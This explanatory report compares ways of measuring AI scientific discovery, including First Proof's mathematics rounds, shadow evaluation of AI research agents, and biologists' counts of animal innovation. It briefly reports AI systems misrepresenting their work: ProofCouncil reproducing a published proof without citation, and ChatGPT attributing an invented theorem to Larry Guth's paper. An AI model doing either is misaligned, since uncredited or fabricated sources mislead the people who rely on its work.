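Referees gave most weight to correctness, but also commented on whether a proof contained new ideas, was well written and credited earlier work. The organisers told them to give any correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", even if its writing or citations were poor. The number of passes therefore measures correctness, and the judgments about novelty are in the written reports.

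Before the test, each contributor wrote a statement about what was new in the human proof and how hard it was to find, which gave the referees something to compare the AI proofs with. Richard Schwartz, who contributed problem 2, had recently solved a famous question about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. He altered the question so that his published theorem didn't apply directly. He predicted that a system would have to find its own proof or recognise his paper as relevant and adapt its argument, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

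All three systems that passed adapted Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and kept his labels for points, without citing it. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected such a paper from a human. ChatGPT cited Schwartz, but only as background for another part of the proof. Most of the difficulty lay in an idea that the systems could look up, though this isn't contamination in the usual sense, since the answer to the altered question had never appeared.

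Problem 5 was whether a certain randomly disturbed equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The contributors had proved that it can't, using a method designed for equations too irregular for the classical tools. ProofCouncil made a classical argument work and proved a stronger intermediate result than the contributors had. All three referees called its proof essentially flawless, and the editors called it novel. ChatGPT's answer to the same problem cited a theorem incorrectly at the decisive step, and the referees thought a non-specialist would find the mistake hard to spot.

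Specialists also helped catch invented sources. On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. That paper contains no such theorem.

### The October round

The third round used proofs of up to 12 pages and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). It also introduced negative marks, so that a system would do better to return nothing than a wrong proof. The correctness score runs from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results for the five systems:

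| System | Base model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Mainly GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 |
| Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, with open weights | 0 of 10 |

Siege returned no answer for five problems and was correct on three of the five it attempted. A simple count of correct answers would give the same score for declining to answer as for submitting nonsense.

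First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Running Astra alone cost $36, while ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and got two more correct answers. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. All of Humanize's submissions contained major errors.

The organisers say that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous round. That would mean ProofCouncil solved seven in June, but the June decisions list six passes. The organisers may have counted problem 6, which they had thought it would plausibly have solved. More importantly, the problems, the permitted length and the scoring all changed between rounds. With only ten problems, five correct is compatible with a true success rate of about 19% to 81%, and seven correct with about 35% to 93%. Astra is probably better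 than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at such problems, but these two scores alone are weak evidence for it. Running the older model on the October problems would have given a direct comparison.

### Unpublished questions in AI research

Many research projects end in a paper whose value is a matter of judgment, unlike a proof, which is either right or wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used unpublished work to test this kind of research too, with a method they call shadow evaluation. They obtained the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

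The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments and full internet access. It did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

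The agents' first ideas were good and much like the directions the authors had taken, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were negative. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. As instructed, they got AI reviews of their drafts, and none of the dozens of reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Each run ended with less than half of the model budget spent.

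The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the papers were too poor for this to have changed the verdict. They also repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes a fault in the first harness a less likely explanation. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and both models are older than Astra, but the study is good evidence of where these particular agents went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

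### Training a model only on the past

An examiner could also test a model on a well-known discovery if all of the model's training data predates it. For example, the examiner could train a model on text from before 1905 and see whether it can work out special relativity.

*MOOSE-Chem* (2024) tried a modest version with existing language models. Three doctoral students took 51 chemistry papers from *Nature*, *Science* and similar journals and divided each into its research background, the ideas that inspired it and its hypothesis. The system then had to produce the hypothesis from the background. *MOOSE-Chem* reports that the system largely rediscovered the main innovations of many papers, and it excludes contamination because it controlled for the papers' online dates and the models' training cutoffs. But the students knew each hypothesis when they wrote the background, and choosing which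 background matters is part of making the discovery. Earlier papers or talks by the same chemists might also have pointed towards the result.

Models trained only on old text would allow a stricter test if their makers could show that no later text had got in. Scanned books may have modern introductions, and archives may give wrong dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers asked their model about each event and measured how well it predicted descriptions of the events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but a wrong answer doesn't rule one out, because the model may have been trained on text about the event and still be unable to recall it.

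*Lüshi-1840* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to infer a model's training cutoff from the date after which its predictions get worse. Its developers trained a model on classical Chinese texts up to 1840, then tested it on year-by-year histories that scholars had compiled later. They expected the model to predict the text less well once the account passed 1840. It did, but so did other models trained on older text, including one whose training collection contained the test work itself. Changes in subject or style can evidently produce much the same pattern as a cutoff.

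A discovery test needs more than training data that is clean on average, since a single leaked page on relativity could give the answer away. Model size is also a problem. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. Its developers consider this the only method guaranteed to keep out later ideas, but the model writes less fluently and coherently than authentic sources. They leave open whether such models can ever reason as well as those trained on today's web. A historical model that failed to find relativity might therefore just be too weak, and critics would look for a leak if one succeeded.

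### Rating ideas that nobody carries out

When there is no answer to compare an idea with, experts can rate its novelty without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it. Such ratings are fairly inexpensive, and they avoid the bias that Kirgis and colleagues had to accept. The nearest common practice is blind peer review of AI-written papers. Reviewers for a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference evaluated three manuscripts from the AI Scientist-v2 system and scored one above the acceptance threshold.

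Peer review is unreliable even for human papers. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, in 2014 and again in 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many generated papers and announce only the acceptances. Readers then don't know how many attempts were made, which is also a problem with the discovery stories.

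Those reviewers at least had results to examine. A rater who sees only a proposal can compare it with what they already know, so the rating measures how unfamiliar the idea is to that person, not whether it works. First Proof includes three attempts that someone rating the ideas alone could have given a good mark. On problem 3, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT both reduced the question to two supporting claims. The referees found a counterexample to one of UCLA's claims and noted that a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's version would settle another open conjecture. On problem 10, ChatGPT had a workable strategy but didn't prove the main technical result it needed.

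*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect this. It places discoveries on a frontier of statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. This frontier also contains false statements, and the theory bounds how many discoveries a model can produce there relative to its errors. A novelty rating would favour statements from this frontier whether they're true or false. In the first shadow evaluation, reviewers gave a paper 3 out of 4 for originality and still rejected it.

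### The price of an unpublished answer

Unpublished answers are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated in February that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and they didn't consider their first ten questions a benchmark. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) mentions a larger set, Benchmarks in Leipzig, with 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. The Leipzig questions must each have a single well-defined answer, which simplifies grading but excludes most questions that ask for a proof.

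Grading proofs by hand takes far more effort than producing them. In October, Astra attempted all ten problems for $36, and thirty mathematicians then met for two days to grade the five systems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that people must repeat this work for every new system, whereas a Lean checker can grade any number of systems. Unlike Lean, however, referees can tell whether an argument is new or borrowed.

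First Proof also publishes its problems and solutions after each round, so each set works as a secret test only once. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes later running another harness on the October problems, offline and with the intended answers removed. A second language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs. This takes much less work than review by a panel of referees, but it can't catch the kind of gap that caused ChatGPT's proof of problem 5 to fail.

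The limit on difficulty is the hardest to remove, because a problem qualifies only if someone has already solved it in a few pages and is willing to delay publication. The unit distance conjecture couldn't have appeared in First Proof before May 2026 because nobody had solved it. Adamczewski and Bloom had warned that First Proof's problems might be too easy for current systems, and in October ProofCouncil missed only one of the ten. The organisers plan another round for January 2027, with separate tests for open-weight and closed systems. If closed systems solve all ten problems, then to tell those systems apart the organisers will need harder problems that mathematicians have already solved.

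## How biologists compared field stories with laboratory puzzles

First Proof gives AI systems fresh problems under fixed conditions, but its scores don't show whether a system will also make discoveries outside the test. Biologists have had the same difficulty with animals, and they have measured how well stories from the wild agree with results from puzzles in captivity. In the nineteenth century, the naturalist George Romanes relied heavily on anecdotes about clever animals. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan responded with a rule that observers shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a simpler one explains what it did. A dog that opens a gate may understand the latch, or it may have moved it once by accident and repeated the movement. Morgan's rule helps observers avoid reading too much into a story, but it doesn't help them choose which stories to consider. In 1911 the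 psychologist Edward Thorndike complained that biologists had "looked for the intelligent and unusual and neglected the stupid and normal" (quoted in Lefebvre, Reader and Sol, 2004, *Brains, Innovations and Evolution in Birds and Primates*).

### From birdwatchers' notes to a rate

Louis Lefebvre, a biologist at McGill University, thought anecdotes could still be useful if researchers collected hundreds of them by a fixed procedure and corrected for the obvious biases. Birds suited this plan because ornithology journals have long printed short notes about odd behaviour, such as tits opening milk bottles in England. Lefebvre et al. (1997), in *Feeding innovations and forebrain size in birds*, searched the notes in nine journals and found 196 new feeding behaviours, or innovations, in North America and 126 in the British Isles. The differences between bird orders were similar in the two regions,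 which makes it less likely that the habits of a few birdwatchers produced them.

By 2004, the procedure worked like this:

1. Readers go through every short note in a chosen set of journals, in some regions as far back as 1930. The set had grown to 67 journals in five parts of the world. The team left out regions with too few journals, such as Japan, and also left out owls, because observers can't see what they do at night.
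2. A note counts as an innovation if its author uses words such as "novel", "unusual" or "never seen before". The author, who knows the species, therefore decides what is new. In one typical case, a herring gull killed rabbits by dropping them, as gulls normally do with shellfish.
3. The team checks that different readers accept the same notes. Their agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Most of the readers didn't know which hypotheses the team wanted to test.
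4. The team counts the accepted notes for each group of birds and corrects the count.

The database of feeding innovations in birds has grown since it held 2,213 innovations. *A global database of feeding innovations in birds* (Lefebvre, 2021) describes 4,455 innovations in 1,689 species.

The correction matters because raw counts partly reflect how many species a group has. One group of songbirds and their relatives contains about 3,500 species, while the New World quails have six. Dividing by the number of species removes most of this problem. Crows had 117 reports, while the order that includes doves had 13 and has three times as many species, so the crows' rate per species was about 27 times higher.

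People also watch some animals more than others. The usual estimate of research effort is the number of published articles on a species. The simplest version of the correction appears in Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024), in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*. They fit a line that predicts the logarithm of a species' innovation count from the logarithm of its article count, and score each species by its distance from the line:

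corrected rate = log(innovations reported) − log(innovations expected from the number of articles)

Suppose the line predicts 10 innovations for a well-known species and 3 for an obscure one, and birdwatchers have reported 12 and 6. The well-known species has 1.2 times its expected number and the obscure species has twice its own, so the obscure species gets the higher rate even though it has half as many reports.

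After these corrections, Lefebvre and colleagues found a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.7 between innovation rate and brain size relative to body size across the major groups of birds. The correlation dropped slightly but remained significant when they allowed for the tendency of related groups to resemble one another. So the counts reflect something about the birds, not just what birdwatchers choose to report.

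### Counting primate innovations

Simon Reader and Kevin Laland applied the same idea to primates in *Social intelligence, innovation, and enhanced brain size in primates* (2002). They compiled 533 instances of innovation, 445 observations of animals learning from others, and 607 episodes of tool use from the literature. Because some primates were studied much more than others, they corrected for research effort by counting articles on each species in *The Zoological Record*, an index of the literature on animals. In the 2004 review, 755 of 7,144 primate articles in that index were about the common chimpanzee, and 17 were about De Brazza's monkey.

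Unlike the bird count, the primate count covers all kinds of behaviour, including social behaviour, and includes reports from captivity. After corrections for research effort and shared ancestry, species with more innovations also tended to have more tool use, more social learning and larger volumes of the brain regions the researchers considered most relevant.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, later extended the search to more than 4,000 articles spanning 75 years. They counted reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, extracting hidden food and deceiving others in 62 species. To avoid counting one event twice, they removed most reports that fitted two categories, such as innovative tool use. The five rates were correlated strongly enough that a single composite score accounted for 65% of the variation among species.

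### Do the counts agree with laboratory tests?

The early comparisons were encouraging but small. Lefebvre and colleagues found positive correlations between birds' innovation counts and their results in two older sets of learning experiments. In one set, the blackbird learned fastest and had the most innovations of the species tested. An experiment with five species in Barbados, which imitated innovative feeding as closely as possible, also suggested a positive relationship. For primates, the rank correlation between innovation and performance on a standard learning task was 0.77, but with only six species. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks only for a relationship in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08, which is not significant at the 5% level.

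Reader and colleagues compared their composite score with performance on many laboratory tasks. Across 18 species, the field score accounted for 36% of the variation in laboratory performance (a correlation of 0.6). When they allowed for shared ancestry, it accounted for 23% and was only just significant. The composite includes four behaviours besides innovation, so this comparison can't show how well innovation counts alone predict laboratory performance.

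Audet and colleagues made the most thorough direct comparison. They tested 203 birds from 15 species, 13 of them wild-caught and two domesticated, and compared each species' results with its innovation rate in the wild. They measured problem-solving by giving each bird four containers of food, which required it to pull out a cork, flip a lid, pierce a sheet of foil, and drag a container out by a stick. Each bird had up to ten five-minute trials with each container and no training in how to open it.

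The birds also took three tests that researchers often use as measures of flexible behaviour. In the self-control test, food was visible inside a transparent cylinder, and a bird had to go round to the open end instead of pecking at the wall. In the associative learning test, it had to learn which of two colours marked the food. The researchers then switched the colours to test reversal learning.

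They separated innovations in the wild into new techniques and new foods. The table shows how each rate related to the number of trials a bird needed, with 95% intervals. A negative number means that birds from more innovative species needed fewer trials:

| Laboratory test | New techniques in the wild | New foods in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | −0.204 (−0.362 to −0.047) | −0.046 (−0.224 to 0.132) |
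| Associative learning | −0.014 (−0.107 to 0.080) | 0.034 (−0.051 to 0.118) |
| Reversal learning | −0.050 (−0.180 to 0.079) | 0.003 (−0.120 to 0.125) |
| Self-control | 0.034 (−0.108 to 0.177) | 0.059 (−0.071 to 0.188) |

The only clear relationship is between problem-solving and new techniques, and it is fairly modest. Both quantities are logarithms, so if the researchers used the same scale for both, a species with twice the expected number of new techniques needed about 13% fewer trials (interval 3% to 22%).

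Audet and colleagues conclude that problem-solving tests are a good laboratory measure of technical innovation and that the other three tests measure something else. The first conclusion has good support, but the second is less certain because the study had only 15 species and the intervals are wide. The interval for reversal learning, for example, includes effects almost as large as the problem-solving effect.

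Still, a species that did well on one test was no more likely to do well on another, apart from the two colour-learning tests. Earlier studies of birds had found that learning tests agreed with innovation counts, but this larger one did not. So whether field stories and laboratory puzzles agree depends on the puzzle, and the puzzle that agreed best with the stories was also the most like the behaviour they described.

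### Objections to the counts and to the tests

Observers may notice and report clever behaviour more readily in animals they already consider clever. Lefebvre et al. (2001) looked for this bias in North America and Australia by counting full-length papers and photographs in birding magazines, and by giving ornithologists a questionnaire about what they would report. According to the 2004 review, none of the biases the team had examined changed the main relationships once the analysis included the number of species or research effort. In the 2011 primate study, Reader and colleagues repeated their analysis without the great apes, the animals observers are most likely to overrate, and got equivalent results.

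Nicolakakis and Lefebvre (2000) counted reports of unusual nesting as well as unusual feeding, because biologists think nest-building depends much less on flexible thinking. If birdwatchers simply wrote more about their favourite birds, the two counts should show the same pattern. Forebrain size predicted feeding innovations but not nesting ones. This supports the feeding counts, though there were 507 feeding reports and only 176 nesting reports, so the study could more easily have missed a relationship for nesting.

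Nicolakakis et al. (2003) explain that a count of innovations taken from the literature will be inflated for groups that researchers study intensively. The correction for this uses the number of articles as a stand-in for the hours people spend watching, a weakness that is harder to check. A species that scientists study mostly through its DNA could have many articles but few observers, so the correction would make it look less innovative than it is.

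Laboratory tests have a different problem, which is that an animal may fail a puzzle because it's frightened or not hungry. *Innovation and behavioral flexibility in wild redfronted lemurs (Eulemur rufifrons)* notes that captive animals often solve technical problems better than wild ones of the same species, possibly because they have lost their fear of human objects. *Innovation across 13 ungulate species* reports that the hoofed animals that solved its puzzle were less afraid of new things and less socially integrated.

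Audet and colleagues took many precautions against this. They tested hungry birds, let each one choose its preferred food, made the containers in three sizes, and first left the cork-sealed flask open so that the birds could get used to it. They also measured how long a bird took to eat after a human disturbance or beside a strange object. Shyer birds were worse at problem-solving but better at self-control and reversal learning. The relationship between problem-solving and new techniques in the wild still held after the researchers accounted for shyness.

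Animals may also have abilities they don't need in the wild. Rooks use tools in captivity but apparently not in nature, according to Reader and colleagues, so a count of field reports would miss this ability.

Neither method shows how an animal found its solution. According to *Using an Innovation Arena to compare wild-caught and laboratory Goffin's cockatoos*, a single innovation doesn't necessarily require an understanding of cause and effect, and exploration may be enough. Morgan made the same point, and it also applies to an AI system that finds a solution through a very long search.

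### What AI researchers could copy

The search rule is the easiest part to copy. Existing collections of AI surprises depend on what people remember or submit, whereas Lefebvre's readers recorded every qualifying note in the journals they had chosen. Someone could do the same for AI by choosing a list of sources and a period in advance, then recording every claimed solution that meets a written definition.

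The definition would have to be stricter than the biologists' keywords. An amateur birdwatcher has little to gain from calling a behaviour new. *British Birds*, the journal that supplied 404 of the 2,213 innovations in 2004, has an editorial board that screens such claims, and its contributors can check them against a standard handbook of what each species eats. AI companies, by contrast, use "novel" in their advertising, and mathematicians have no handbook that lists every proved result. Even a problem listed as open may already have a published solution, as Google DeepMind's researchers found with the Erdős problems.

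It would also help to record different kinds of success separately, as Audet and colleagues did with new foods and new techniques. Adapting a known argument and introducing a new method in a proof may reflect different abilities, so combining them could hide a real relationship between either kind of success and a puzzle score.

AI research could do much better than biology at estimating effort. Nobody knows how many hours people have spent watching crows, but a laboratory can log every attempt its model makes, including the failures, and the computing used. Counting articles about a model would be a poor substitute, since it would mostly measure the model's fame.

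The laboratories also decide which results to release. Correcting for effort makes groups comparable only if observers in each group report successes about equally often. Suppose two laboratories each try 1,000 problems and solve 50, but one publishes all 50 and the other publishes its best five. Dividing published solutions by attempts gives success rates of 5% and 0.5% for equally good systems. The biologists could look for such differences in reporting with photographs, questionnaires and nesting reports, because many independent people had written the notes. Outsiders can do little of this with a company's unpublished results.

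Animals are simpler to study than AI in two other ways. A crow described in 1975 had much the same abilities as a crow today, so biologists can collect reports over decades, while companies replace AI models within months. Wild birds also usually get no help, whereas a mathematician may have steered the AI for weeks, as Alpöge did with Claude. A count of AI discoveries would therefore need to record human help as well as the number of attempts.

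## Whether puzzle scores and discoveries agree

Audet and colleagues compared 15 bird species, so few that their estimates had wide margins of error. The published papers on FrontierMath Erdős and OpenProblemBench cover only ten AI models between them, and two of those have no ARC-AGI score. The remaining eight are too few to settle whether models that do better on new puzzles also do better on unsolved problems, but enough to test some claims about this relationship.

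Puzzle scores and discoveries could agree in several ways. They might rank models in the same order, they might improve at the same time, or puzzle scores might predict which models will go on to solve open problems. One of these can be true without the others. For example, children's height and vocabulary both grow from year to year, but the tallest child in a class doesn't usually know the most words.

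### The same models on both kinds of test

Most of the ARC-AGI scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* list as of late November 2026. GPT-5.5's score comes from ARC Prize's replay analysis, and Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's report on that model. The OpenProblemBench figures are averages of the verdicts of four AI judges. A dash means there is no score.

| Model | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenProblemBench | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
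|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | 14.0% | 95.0% | 62.7% (99.95% with the adapter) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | 7.0% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | – | 90.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | – | 89.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 | – | – | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | – | 6.7% | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 6.1% | 60.4% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 5.5% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | – | 3.7% | 65.8% | – |
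| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 2.4% | 72.9% | 3.3% |

ARC Prize lists Astra and Sol together with their smaller versions, and the table is based on the assumption that each entry's score belongs to the largest model. Some of the gaps in ARC Prize's testing have practical causes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, although the foundation published Astra's more expensive runs elsewhere. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window limited that model to one reasoning setting on the games. The missing ARC-AGI-3 scores for the two Fable models matter most, because Fable 5.1 was among Astra's closest rivals in September.

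Astra has the highest score in every column, but on the Erdős list it leads the others by only two conjectures. Since all five models tried the same 68 conjectures, the right comparison is a paired test, which counts only the conjectures on which two models got different results. Astra and Sol differed on two, and Astra won both. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win either conjecture, so the probability that the same model would win both is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5.

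Astra would have needed to solve six conjectures, about 9% of the list, for its lead over a model that solved none to be significant at the usual 5% level. Solving five would give p = 0.0625, and solving six would give p = 0.031. Li and colleagues applied the same test when they moved Qwen3.8-Max from one harness to another. Qwen gained one solution and lost three, which gives p = 0.625.

Astra's later attempts make its lead more credible than the test suggests. After the benchmark run, it disproved conjecture 74 in all five further attempts and proved conjecture 126 in all three. Sol had failed at both in its only attempt. Counting Sol's attempt and Astra's later ones, there was one failure in six attempts at conjecture 74 and one in four at conjecture 126. If the two models had the same chance on each conjecture, both failures would be Sol's about 4% of the time (1/6 × 1/4). This is decent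 evidence that Astra is better at those two conjectures, though Adamczewski and Bloom changed the setup between some of the attempts.

On OpenProblemBench, the four judges credited Sol with 7, 6, 5 and 5 solutions, and Astra with 15, 13, 9 and 9. The result of the paired test depends on how many problems both models solved. The most favourable case for Astra is that it solved every problem Sol did. The p-values would then be 0.008 and 0.016 for the first two judges and 0.125 for each of the others, so only the first two judges' verdicts could show a clear difference between the models.

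Below the two OpenAI models, the order on OpenProblemBench is the reverse of the order on ARC-AGI-2. Of the other three models with scores on both, Kimi K3 did best on OpenProblemBench, followed by GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The rank correlation over all five models is 0.6, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Five models in random order would have a correlation at least that high 17.5% of the time. Only Astra, Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have scores on both OpenProblemBench and ARC-AGI-3. Their order is the same on both, which would happen by chance one time in six.

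### Mathematics moved first, on one version of the test

The dates are easier to compare than the rankings. The table lists the main mathematical results of 2026 alongside the best ARC-AGI-3 score by any public model at the time.

| Date | Result in mathematics | Best ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | GPT-5.2 Pro proves Erdős problem 728 | Test not yet released |
| April | GPT-5.4 Pro solves Erdős problem 1196 | 0.5% |
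| 20 May | Internal OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | Below 1% |
| 19 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, with Claude Fable 5 | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| 1 August | Ten results from an internal version of Astra | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| 1–3 September | Astra resolves 2 of 68 Erdős conjectures | 62.7%, or 99.9% with the adapter (Astra) |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts from an unreleased OpenAI model | 99.9% (Astra with the adapter) |
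| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis, by Alpöge with Claude | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a senior OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found the solutions in existing papers, and Weil deleted the post, according to The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* gives 4 January as the date of the first largely autonomous solution that Tao accepted. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that, soon afterwards, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of one to two per cent, with most successes on easier problems.

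In the spring, OpenAI's models solved open problems while failing at games that members of the public could finish, so ARC-AGI-3 scores alone would have been a poor guide to their abilities. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% on ARC-AGI-3. Its more powerful version, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved Erdős problem 1196 in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Tao thought the solution revealed a link between two areas of mathematics that nobody had described, and that it would be a meaningful contribution well beyond the problem. The unit distance disproof followed a month later. Bloom had ranked the problem among his ten favourites from Erdős and thought a solution was a long way off.

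But OpenAI never published an ARC-AGI score for the model that disproved the conjecture, so nobody outside the company knows how it would have done. The same is true of the unreleased model behind the October manuscripts, and Alpöge hasn't said which version of Claude he used. Laboratories usually have better models than the public does, and the order of events also depends on when the foundation receives a model. A version of Astra had produced ten mathematical results by 1 August, but Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score appeared only with its release a month later. This delay may explain some or all of mathematics' apparent lead.

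How far puzzle scores led discoveries also depends on the version of ARC-AGI. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 reached 75% in December 2024, 17 months before the unit distance disproof. On ARC-AGI-2, the best system had reached 54% by the end of 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72% at about the start of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored only about 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The first two versions can be used to argue that puzzle scores gave early warning of discoveries, and the third to argue that they lagged behind.

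The harness also affects when scores appear to rise. In OpenAI's experiment, Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when the model could keep its earlier work. This suggests that the foundation's standard test understated what models could do in the spring and summer. If the adapter had existed in March, the rise might have started earlier and looked less sudden.

Discoveries show hardly any trend to compare with the puzzle scores. The success rate was 1–2% in the January database and roughly 9% in OpenAI's October release, but the two covered different problems and used very different amounts of computing.

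### Different abilities or different difficulty

Puzzle scores and discoveries appear to disagree most clearly at the extremes. The evolved systems in the collection by Lehman and colleagues produced designs that surprised experts, yet none could attempt an ARC puzzle. Adrian Thompson's circuit could only tell two tones apart. At the other extreme, Astra finished almost every game in ARC-AGI-3 but resolved only 3% of Bloom's conjectures.

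The case of evolution partly rests on a confusion between a method and what it produces. Evolutionary search does well on ARC-AGI. In ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, a paper on evolving programs with self-improving language models took second place, and others on evolutionary search were among the runners-up. These systems evolve programs that solve the puzzles, whereas Thompson evolved circuits that recognised a tone.

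Puzzle scores and discoveries still differ in how they treat failed attempts. A player in ARC-AGI-3 loses credit for every move beyond the human baseline, while a discovery counts in full however many attempts it took. Thompson's search needed 5,000 generations, and Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on computing for the attempts that led to Astra's five resolutions. A system that learns slowly but can keep trying after thousands of failures may therefore make discoveries and still score very badly in the games. Its discoveries then reflect persistence and a reliable way to check answers as much as quick learning.

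A simpler explanation for Astra's case is that the two tests differ in difficulty. *ARC Prize 2025* describes tasks that are hard for AI but easy for people, and the foundation keeps only those that at least two people can solve. Bloom chose unsolved problems, most of which people had worked on for decades. Even if success on both tests depended on a single ability, a model could score near the top of one and near the bottom of the other.

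A formula makes this concrete. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, its Capabilities Index, and fits a curve to each benchmark that gives the expected score at each level of capability. In the standard form of such a curve,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and k is the steepness of the curve. Take two invented tests with difficulties of 150 and 180 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 165 would score about 95% on the first and 5% on the second. Raising its capability to 175 would add only four points to its score on the easy test but 22 points to its score on the hard one. Once a model is near the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3, its gains would show up almost entirely on harder problems.

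Progress on the Erdős list after September fits this picture. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of its problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release. That isn't a benchmark score, but it suggests that Astra's 3% didn't reflect a fixed limit on what puzzle-solving models can do.

Difficulty alone can't explain why, in the cross-table, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does better than Kimi K3 on puzzles but worse on open problems. DeepSeek beat Kimi by 12.5 points on ARC-AGI-2, while the judges of OpenProblemBench credited Kimi with more full solutions. There are too few full solutions to separate the two models under any of the four judges, but the difference is clearer when substantial advances are also counted. On average, the judges found a full solution or a substantial advance in 74% of Kimi's answers and 28% of DeepSeek's, and every judge put Kimi's share at least twice as high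 as DeepSeek's.

So puzzle scores don't seem to match success at research for these two models. Different harnesses may explain some of the mismatch, because Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek in its maker's own harness and Kimi in another. When they moved Qwen between harnesses, its number of substantial partial results fell from 68 to 59, a smaller change than the gap between Kimi and DeepSeek.

Difficulty also varies widely within a list of open problems. By the Qwen judge's count, Astra solved one of the 46 mathematics problems in OpenProblemBench and eight of the 36 in physics. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to how they selected problems, since they favoured broad, old conjectures in mathematics and extensions of particular constructions in physics. If they had published only the physics problems, Astra's score from this judge would have been about 22% instead of 11%,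 and the gap between its puzzle and research scores would have been narrower.

### Stronger models do better on almost everything

Puzzle scores and discoveries may agree simply because a newer model with more training is usually better at puzzles, mathematics, programming and translation alike, so nearly any two tests will rank it above an older one. Psychologists long ago found similar correlations between people's abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that "general intelligence" in psychology describes these correlations, not simply the number of abilities a person has.

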